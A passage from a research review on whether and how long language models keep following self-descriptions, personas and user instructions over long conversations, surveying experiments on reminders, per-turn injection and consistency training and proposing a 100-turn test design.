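Dokme and Heck also tested whether a value still influences the model after the user replaces it. They built 214 pairs of conversations per model. Both conversations in a pair mentioned the same two values in the same places, and only the closing remark, which determined whether the earlier value was still current, differed. Blocking the earlier mention reduced support for its value by an average of 14.7 log-probability units when the value was current and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. By this measure, a replaced value kept about 43% of its influence.

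They then followed updates for four more turns. Right after a change, all eight models depended more on the user's mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four (Llama-8B, Mistral-7B and two OLMo models) depended more on the old mention.

This result doesn't show that these models had gone back to the old value, because the test blocked only the original mentions. If someone had repeated the new value in the meantime, blocking its first mention would make little difference. The user-profile experiment has the same redundancy problem. The number of usable conversations also fell from 727 to 334 over the four turns, so the comparison doesn't follow the same cases throughout.

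Old values do cause some errors. In 753 natural updates, Qwen-7B used the old value instead of the new one 29 times. Blocking the old mention corrected 17 of those errors, while blocking random text corrected 3. For Llama-8B, blocking the old mention corrected 47 of 121 errors, while blocking random text corrected 8. Blocking the old mention made only 2 of Qwen-7B's 692 correct answers wrong.

### Available, but left out of the answer

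Dokme and Heck summarize their account as "append, select, deploy". A conversation adds new statements without erasing old ones. The model then has to select the statements that currently apply and use them in what it writes. It can fail at either of these last two steps while all the text remains readable.

They looked for these errors in queries that left out a requirement. For each omission, they checked whether the model's internal vectors showed the requirement as active and which value the model would favor if it had to give one. Then they added only the requirement's name to the query and let the model complete it.

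| Internal signs before the repair | Omissions in Qwen-7B | Repaired in Qwen-7B | Repaired in Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement not active | 230 | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Requirement active, wrong value favored | 38 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Requirement active, wrong value not favored | 197 | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% | 13.3% |

The 197 omissions in the third row are the clearest cases in which Qwen-7B had the information it needed but didn't use it. In nearly all of them, supplying the requirement's name, such as "price", was enough to get the right value into the query. The method accounts for some of this success, because the researchers also supplied the name when they checked which value the model favored.

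These percentages should not be applied to self-descriptions. A price range has its own field in the query, a correct value, and a user who expects the model to respect it. A self-description such as "I always tell people when I'm unsure" has no such field, and nobody has told the model to follow it. It may also be harder to tell whether a self-description still applies. If the user later says "just give me the hours", they may be asking the model to drop the caution, or they may just be impatient.

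The distinction between availability and use also applies to self-descriptions, and so does the repair test. An experimenter could begin the assistant's answer about the museum with "As for how sure I am," in conversations that contain the self-description and in others that contain a neutral sentence instead. If the answers in the two sets of conversations differ only when this opening is added, the model still had access to the self-description but needed a cue to use it.

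### Swapping the model's own turns

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a swapping test on text that models had written themselves. Five models worked on tasks such as coding and math while a simulated user revealed the requirements bit by bit. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

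Some effects were larger than the average. The researchers also took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the requirements at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six attempts per conversation, some would improve by chance. In a subset of Qwen3-14B conversations, though, the edits helped more than regenerating the replies.

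So a model's earlier words can have a strong effect at one point in a conversation and none at most others. These replies were answers to tasks, and a self-description might have a different effect. But testing a self-description at only one later turn could easily miss the turns where it influences the model's behavior.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* by David Fraile Navarro describes the closest case to a self-statement that remains in the transcript but is no longer followed. Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, exchanged messages with its user on Discord. Between conversations, the software sent Paul automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user greeted Paul as usual, and the agent replied that it had no direct access to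 Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

The failure was caused by the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its messages and tools. It included the persona in the system message when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a test session, the system message shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona, but with the persona in the system message, the model did not fail in any of 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the incident.

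This removed the persona's text and also its influence on the keys and values of Paul's old replies, because the model processed those replies without the persona at the beginning. The keys and values of earlier tokens carry much more information than the words alone. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that the 101st token in Llama 3 70B has 64,000 attention connections to the first 100 tokens, each carrying 128 numbers that depend on the preceding text. Like a broad block, the removal cut off both direct reading and relay, and left only what the conversation itself contained about Paul.

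In the main experiment, sessions had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeat exchanges before the user's greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognize that the user was talking to it on Discord, or answered the user with the code meant for heartbeats.

| Heartbeat exchanges | Failures without the persona in the system message | Agent treated Paul as someone else |
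|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In total, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 in which the persona was in the system message on every turn. Failures didn't become more common with more heartbeats, which is evidence against a gradual decline. However, every session had already failed after one heartbeat, so the failure rate could not have risen. The number of heartbeats did affect how sessions failed. Replies containing only the heartbeat code fell from 5 of 10 after one exchange to none after 15, and articulate refusals to speak as Paul replaced them.

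Losing the persona from the system message was not enough to cause the problem. Another test replaced the heartbeats with a conversation with a person that included many details of Paul's persona. The agent then had no persona in its system message, but it didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. The conversation alone could apparently maintain the persona for at least one more turn. Fraile Navarro acknowledges that this test changed two things at once, by adding both a human conversation partner and material about Paul. A long conversation with a person about an unrelated topic, such as spreadsheets, would help to separate their effects.

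Putting the persona back in the system message at the time of the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. It also made the agent speak as Paul again in five sessions that had already gone wrong. One agent that failed to recover had described the user's message as "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me." It still had the information about who Paul was but wasn't speaking as him. Fraile Navarro distinguishes a *represented* identity, which the context describes, from an *enacted* one, which the model speaks as.

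### Recovery that was only apparent

In the original incident, the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking normally. In the experiment, the same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions.

Agents that seemed to have recovered usually still weren't speaking as Paul. When Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system message. These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the raters disagreed about answers such as those in which the agent called itself "Paul" but said Opus 4.5 was "under the hood". The original scheme gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the revision didn't create the difference.

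In a further test, the user's greeting left out the name "Paul." None of the ten agents treated Paul as a third party, and all seemed to behave normally. When asked directly, all ten said they were Claude. This makes the 20 successful sessions after the persona-rich conversation harder to interpret. The score for those sessions shows that the agent didn't disown Paul, but it doesn't show that the agent would have called itself Paul.

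The model may also have returned to "Claude" either because that is its trained default or because the harness's system message, which remained in place, encouraged that identity. Running the test with an empty system message could separate these explanations. These results come from one model in one harness, and the heartbeats came in quick succession rather than over days.

A normal-sounding reply is therefore poor evidence that the "I'm Paul" identity has lasted. A failure is also poor evidence that the identity decays with distance, since a missing system message can cause a failure after one heartbeat. The experimenter should log the model's complete input at every turn, because the visible chat would have looked the same with or without the persona in the system message.

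### Surviving through later text

The persona-rich conversation seems to have helped because the model had just been speaking as Paul. More generally, a statement can influence what the model writes, and that text can then influence the next reply even if the model no longer uses the statement.

Xiang tested this by letting models write freely after different openings instead of giving them an identical continuation. The openings came in pairs that differed in one detail, in wording, in genre or in language. Each opening produced 32 texts. A simple classifier used word counts from a short stretch of each text to predict which opening the text had followed. The classifier had no access to the opening or the model's internal vectors.

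After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the opening's language with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 0.5. It could no longer identify the detail, the wording or the genre.

In free writing, French lasts because a French opening makes the first words more likely to be French, and each French word makes the next one more likely to be French too. Better memory of the language doesn't explain it, because when the same text followed both openings, a difference in language faded from Pythia's internal vectors at about the same rate as a one-word change. The effect isn't permanent. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts switched language, mostly to Chinese.

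This evidence comes from three scenes and two very small models, and none of the openings was a self-description. The classifier was also much better suited to identifying the language of a text than its other properties. A few words are enough to recognize French, but the classifier read only 8 or 32 tokens at a time, which may be too few to recognize a newspaper style even if the style was still present.

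### Acted out every turn, or never used

A simple model shows how long this kind of copying could preserve an influence. Suppose an assistant flags its doubts with probability $p_1$ if its previous reply did so and $p_0$ if it didn't, and nothing else matters. The difference between conversations with and without the self-description then changes as follows:

$$E_{n+1}=(p_1-p_0)\,E_n,\qquad E_n=(p_1-p_0)^n\,E_0$$

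The refusals that Simhi and colleagues studied carried over from one reply to the next by 57 points. If expressions of doubt carried over as strongly, an initial effect of 15 points would shrink to $15\times 0.57^5\approx 0.9$ points after five more replies. With a carryover of 98 points, which might be realistic for a habit as self-sustaining as writing in French, 5.5 points would remain after 50 replies.

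Copying therefore makes an influence last only if a reply that shows the behavior almost always leads the next reply to show it too. Real models can also copy from replies further back, which would slow the decline. But the negative coupling in many tuned models suggests that stating a doubt once might make an assistant less likely to do so again. If so, acting on the statement could weaken its influence.

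The statement "I always tell people when I'm unsure" has a good chance of lasting this way if every question gives the assistant something to be unsure about. But the copied behavior may be narrower than the statement. An assistant that has put "probably" in 20 answers might keep writing "probably" without being any better at admitting real uncertainty.

Forty-eight turns about train times do not reinforce an earlier statement such as "I have no preferences." If the user then asks for the assistant's favorite museum, the model has to find the original statement and apply it. Dokme and Heck's results suggest that a suitable question can restore the influence of text from several turns earlier, but nobody has tested whether a question at turn 50 can do this for an early self-description.

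One statement can contain both biography and tone. After "I'm Paul, I grew up in Leeds and I like to keep things cheerful", every reply might be cheerful but show no trace of Leeds. The tone could then outlast the biography, as language outlasted details in Xiang's experiment.

An experimenter could measure how much practice matters by starting each conversation with either "I always tell people when I'm unsure" or a neutral sentence, then asking about the museum at turn 50. Before that turn, every fifth question would be hard to answer with certainty in half of the conversations, and all the questions would be easy in the other half. If the self-description made a bigger difference after the hard questions, the experimenter could block first the original sentence and then the assistant's earlier expressions of doubt to see which the final answer depended on.

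## Renewing a self-description during a conversation

Someone who wants "I always tell people when I'm unsure" to keep its influence for 100 turns doesn't have to rely on the first reply alone. The sentence can appear again once, on a schedule or in every request. The model can also restate it, or developers can train the model to be more consistent. (Boosting attention to the original sentence is another option, but only for people who can modify how the model runs.)

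| Method | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restate it once | A short exchange that stays in the transcript | Behavior improves in the next reply, then slips back |
| Restate it on a schedule | More tokens and more interruptions | The assistant responds to the reminder instead of the user |
| Supply it on every turn | Tokens in every request, and software to choose the text | The software supplies the wrong text or an outdated version |
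| Have the model restate it | Extra text before each reply | The new version omits or changes part of the old one |
| Train for consistency | Computing, training data and access to the weights | Other abilities get worse, or the model won't drop the behavior on request |

In nearly all the evidence, researchers, developers or users wrote the text that was renewed.

### One reminder in a coding session

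Ding and colleagues tested whether one short exchange could bring back the hedged assistant manner that many models lose in long coding sessions. They wrote two user messages and two assistant replies, about 78 tokens in total. The first user message reminds the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about its relationship with the user. The second asks for a bare one-line command, and the reply gives an example.

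The two halves had separate effects. Models given only the identity reminder disclaimed preferences again but gave a bare command about 30% of the time. Models given only the example gave a bare command about 95% of the time but still stated preferences.

With the full exchange, nearly all 23 models scored close to the maximum of 3 on the preference questions. The table shows results for the four Anthropic models, including those from a version that put the identity reminder in the system prompt instead.

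| Model | After filler | After the real session | With the exchange | With the system-prompt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 2.50 |

The exchange did more than undo the drift, though Ding and colleagues describe it as restoring the assistant's manner. Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted, yet its score tripled, and Sonnet 4.5 ended at twice its filler score. The models were told in the reminder that they had no aesthetic preferences and were then asked for their favorite programming language, so the reminder almost gave them the answer.

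The researchers found no decay in the self-description's influence over the distances they tested. Sonnet 4.5 still got the maximum score on all five questions after 20 rounds of generic coding messages, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the maximum about 100 assistant messages later. Repeating the exchange every 30 messages made no visible difference. But when scores are at the maximum, the influence can weaken somewhat without lowering them.

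The effect faded in a harder test. Sonnet 5 had to produce four exact output formats that the exchange had never mentioned, such as a table with fixed columns. Right after the exchange, it succeeded 12.9 percentage points more often than it did without the exchange. About 100 messages later, the advantage had fallen to 3.3 points. So the same exchange can influence some behaviors for longer than others.

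### What the placebos show

Ding and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the reminder's content by replacing it with unrelated material in the same four-message form. The three placebos were requests for bare unit conversions, short headings, and numbered lists, respectively. They tested these on Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
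| Placebo, headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo, unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo, numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The 78-token exchange | 2.91 |
| The instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The exchange raised the score by 1.37 points, and the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62, so roughly a quarter to nearly half of the gain came from inserting any tidy, disciplined exchange. The researchers report an advantage of 0.91 over the best placebo, but this excludes the numbered lists, a placebo they had designed earlier. The advantage over the numbered lists is 0.75. On the four output formats, the placebo worked about as well as the real exchange. The success rate was 89.4% with the placebo, 90.2% with the real exchange, and 82.1% with nothing inserted.

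Stating the instructions twice, once before the session and once right before the question, worked at least as well as the exchange. This method used about 160 tokens. Because the second statement was always next to the question, the method's high score doesn't measure how long the effect would last.

A recovery after a reminder doesn't show that the reminder brought back a statement the model had forgotten. An unrelated exchange can produce part of the recovery, and the reminder is also a new statement with its own effect. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the reminder worked even though there was no earlier statement about preferences for the models to forget.

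When the researchers reminded the model of the coding session's original goal, any benefit on the preference questions faded toward the level seen with no reminder.

### When to remind, and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) compared the timing and content of reminders. The early text was a system message that assigned the persona of a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms. The student talked with a friend about school for 28 turns. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played the student in 1,200 conversations. The same models also served as judges, rating the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms every four turns, for a total score from 0 to 54.

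A short reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, without repeating any of it, and a full reminder repeated the whole persona. For a third kind, specific corrections, another model compared the latest symptom ratings with those from turn 4 and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. The short and full reminders came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its turn-4 level. The specific corrections came only when the score had moved that much.

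| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more reminders, typically four or five per conversation instead of three, whether short or full. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not significant at either symptom level alone.

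The specific corrections did best by far, but the comparison favors them. The model that wrote them was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could correct exactly what the judges were measuring. It was also given the recent conversation. The study can't separate these advantages from the benefit of specific wording.

All the reminders came rather late. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points. The fitted rate of decline accounts for only about 12 of those after turn 8, so about 8 points were lost before the first reminder could have any effect. This is why the score still fell by almost 8 points with the specific corrections, despite the 87% reduction.

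The benefit of each reminder was also brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a full reminder and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the steep early drop. One likely reason is that the software removed each reminder after a single reply, whereas the exchange used by Ding and colleagues stayed in the transcript. The last fixed reminder came just before the final ratings, so the scores at turn 28 may be higher than they would have been a few turns later.

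In a separate set of runs, five fixed reminders did only slightly better than three. With the full persona, the final score was 13.6 for five reminders and 13.2 for three. With the short reminder, the scores were 12.2 and 10.9, respectively. The study had no placebo, so some of each reminder's benefit could be the general kind that Ding and colleagues found.

Dongre and colleagues also used a fixed schedule. In their customer service simulations, a model played a customer with an assigned goal and personality, and a message at turns 4 and 7 restated the goal. On a five-point scale, a judge model's average rating of how well the customer stayed on course rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen2-7B and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama-3.1-70B. Divergence from GPT-4.1 changed much less, falling by 6% to 12%, and some of that fall may have occurred because both models were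 responding to the same recent reminder.

Their paper reports that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium level of drift in the rewriting task, but its table shows that the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The regression behind these estimates is unreliable, so the judge's ratings are better evidence that the reminders helped.

### User turn or system message

People who build coding agents have reached similar conclusions by trial and error. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Its system prompt might tell it to run the tests after every edit, but in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls, the agent often stopped following such instructions. OpenDev now checks for eight kinds of problems, such as declaring a job finished with items still on the to-do list, and inserts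 a short reminder just before the model's next step.

Bui found that the agent complied noticeably more often when these reminders were user messages rather than system messages, but gives no figures. Bui's explanation is that after 40 turns, a new system message no longer stands out, while a user message seems to call for a response. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that all four Anthropic models scored lower with the system-prompt version. However, the text in that version was also further back in the conversation than the user messages, so the message role may not have caused the difference.

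The user role isn't always stronger, as *Position, Role or Label?* showed by giving the gpt-oss models conflicting instructions. A system message can also bring a persona back late in a conversation, as it did in some of the failed sessions with Paul. Experimenters should therefore test both roles on the model they are using.

Two more of Bui's lessons apply to self-descriptions. Specific reminders, such as "read the file again", worked better than general ones, such as "try again". Reminders at every step made the agent respond to them instead of doing its work, so OpenDev limits most reminders to between one and three uses. A museum assistant with the same problem might start every answer by promising to be honest about its doubts.

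### Supplying the statement on every turn

Including a statement in every request is a more reliable way to keep it available. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REA that puts the user's lasting instructions, such as a limit on the length of all future answers, at the start of each request. REA then adds only the earlier exchanges that seem relevant to the current question.

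A Mistral 7B model using REA scored 8.18 for adherence with the instructions fixed at the start and 1.95 without them. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because REA would otherwise often omit the exchange that contained the instructions, which is truncation rather than a decay in their influence. The same model with the full history scored 5.76, which is a fairer baseline, although REA also includes extra training.

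Keeping all of the model's own earlier replies seemed to reduce adherence. With the fixed instructions in place, adherence was 6.63 when REA kept all of those replies, 7.89 when it discarded them all, and 8.18 when it kept only the relevant ones.

REA adds about 12% to the response time in two-turn conversations but is almost three times as fast as the plain model in very long ones, because it shortens the history. The bigger drawback is that software has to select what to keep. A small model finds 89% of the lasting instructions, but 38% of the messages it selects aren't lasting instructions. Because it checks only the user's messages, it would never select "I always tell people when I'm unsure" from the assistant's first reply, and REA might later compress or omit that reply. Anyone who uses such a system to preserve a self-description has to add the sentence deliberately.

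The method can also preserve a whole assigned persona, as the *ANIMASK* replays showed.

### Asking the model to write the reminder

If a model restates its self-description, the restatement is also a self-statement. In the closest test, Varshney and Yadav told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had not yet trained further, to list the current and withdrawn formatting rules before each answer. Its adherence to current rules fell from 79% to 59%, and the share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

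Only 0.3% of the lists the model wrote matched the true set of rules. The model left rules out, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the subject of the conversation and never listed a withdrawn one. When a program supplied a correct list of current rules, adherence was 88%, compared with 80% without a list on the same test.

Copying one fixed sentence is much easier than keeping track of changing rules, and larger models might manage both. But a self-description could still lose its meaning gradually as an assistant restates it. The assistant might restate "I always tell people when I'm unsure" as "I aim to be accurate", and then base its next restatement on that. Comparing every restatement with the original would catch this, and having software insert the original wording would prevent it.

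If a user asks the assistant to stop flagging doubts, it is probably better to delete the sentence about doubts from the reminder than to add that it no longer applies. In the experiment, when the program's list included withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", the model followed those rules 38% of the time, compared with 13% with no list.

### Training for consistency

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep track of the rules. They first fine-tuned it on correct lists and on replies that followed the rules, and then on its own successful attempts. Finally, they used preference training to make the better reply in each pair more likely. Most of the worse replies followed a rule that the user had withdrawn.

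| Llama-3.1-8B | Follows current rules | Follows withdrawn rules | Score on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 13% | 72.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 85% | 25% | 66.7% |
| After preference training | 83% | 9% | 66.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model wrote a perfect list on 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rules, but it followed withdrawn rules almost twice as often as before. It could report that a rule no longer applied and still follow it. Preference training fixed this problem but did not improve the lists.

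The last column shows that the model scored 6.5 points lower after training on IFEval, a general test of following instructions. Averaging the weights from before and after training recovered most of that loss and raised adherence to current rules to 89%, but the averaged model followed withdrawn rules about as often as the model had before training.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to stay in character as an assigned persona, such as a patient, a student or a social chat partner. A judge model gave each message a reward between 0 and 1 for consistency, and they used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, to make high-reward messages more likely. One version of the reward measures agreement with the persona, and another measures agreement with the model's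 own earlier lines. Of these methods, training with the second reward comes closest to training a model to stay consistent with what it has said about itself.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the training reduced inconsistency by over 55%. Compared with the untrained Llama-8B-Instruct, consistency was 58.5% higher in open-ended conversation, 37.6% higher in the mental health task and 20.6% higher in education. Consistency also stayed high as the dialogues grew longer, and human ratings supported the improvement.

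A model rewarded for consistency can avoid contradicting itself by saying little that is specific. The reward also favors repeating false statements as much as true ones, so an assistant that once claimed to have visited Lyon would earn more by continuing to claim it. Training with this reward also changes the model's default behavior, so an experimenter has to measure the behavior without the self-description again before estimating any effect.

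### A plan for 100 turns

Suppose an experimenter wants to find out how often "I always tell people when I'm unsure" needs renewing over 100 turns of travel planning. The experimenter prepares two versions of the conversation, one with this sentence in the assistant's first reply and one with a neutral sentence in its place. Both versions then continue with the same recorded turns.

The experimenter copies each version after turns 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 and, in each copy, asks about the museum's opening hours. The first checks are closer together to catch any early drop. At each point, the experimenter also asks something the assistant certainly knows, such as the capital of France. If the assistant starts to express doubt about that answer, the self-description is making it hedge rather than say honestly what it knows.

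Turns 49 and 50 then contain one of three exchanges of equal length:

- **Restatement:** the user asks how the assistant handles uncertainty, and it replies, "I always tell people when I'm unsure."
- **Placebo:** the user asks how it gives distances, and it replies, "I always give distances in kilometers."
- **Nothing renewed:** the user asks about a train, and it answers.

The placebo is also a first-person promise, so it controls for the form of the restatement as well as its length and position. Two openings and three exchanges make six versions. The experimenter probes each version after turns 50, 54, 66 and 100, which are 0, 4, 16 and 50 turns after the exchange. Collecting 1,000 museum answers for each version at each point requires 24,000 answers. With the 12,000 from the first half, the whole plan requires 36,000.

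Here are some invented results for turn 50, as the share of answers that flag doubt.

| First reply | Nothing renewed | Placebo | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| Neutral sentence | 47% | 54% | 68% |

In the top row, the restatement adds 20 points. The placebo adds 7, so the content of the restatement accounts for the other 13. But in the bottom row, an assistant that had never described itself this way gains 21 points. The recovery is therefore not evidence that the assistant had forgotten its first description, or that the restatement revived it.

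A revival would look different. Let $B$ be the share of answers that flag doubt, with the first label giving the opening and the second the exchange. The experimenter can calculate

$$V=\bigl(B_{\text{self, placebo}}-B_{\text{neutral, placebo}}\bigr)-\bigl(B_{\text{self, none}}-B_{\text{neutral, none}}\bigr)$$

Here $V=(57-54)-(50-47)=0$. A clearly positive $V$ would mean that an unrelated interruption had increased the effect of the original sentence, so the sentence must still have been available. With 1,000 answers in each cell, the margin of error for $V$ is about ±6 points, so we could detect only a fairly large revival.

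The results of the later probes determine how often to renew the self-description. Suppose the restatement's advantage over the placebo is 13 points at first, 12 after 4 turns, 10 after 16 and 3 after 50. Renewing the sentence every 16 turns would then keep at least three quarters of its initial advantage, if later restatements work as well as the first. The first renewal should come earlier if the probes at turns 4 and 8 show a sharp drop.

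A final run can test this schedule with live replies, since a recording can't show whether the assistant would start repeating the sentence. The experimenter should place the last probe just before a renewal is due, when the effect should be weakest. If the assistant mentions its honesty more often but flags no more doubts about the museum, the reminders are too frequent or too general. The experimenter could then try a more specific one, such as "Opening hours change, so I'll tell you when I haven't been able to check them."
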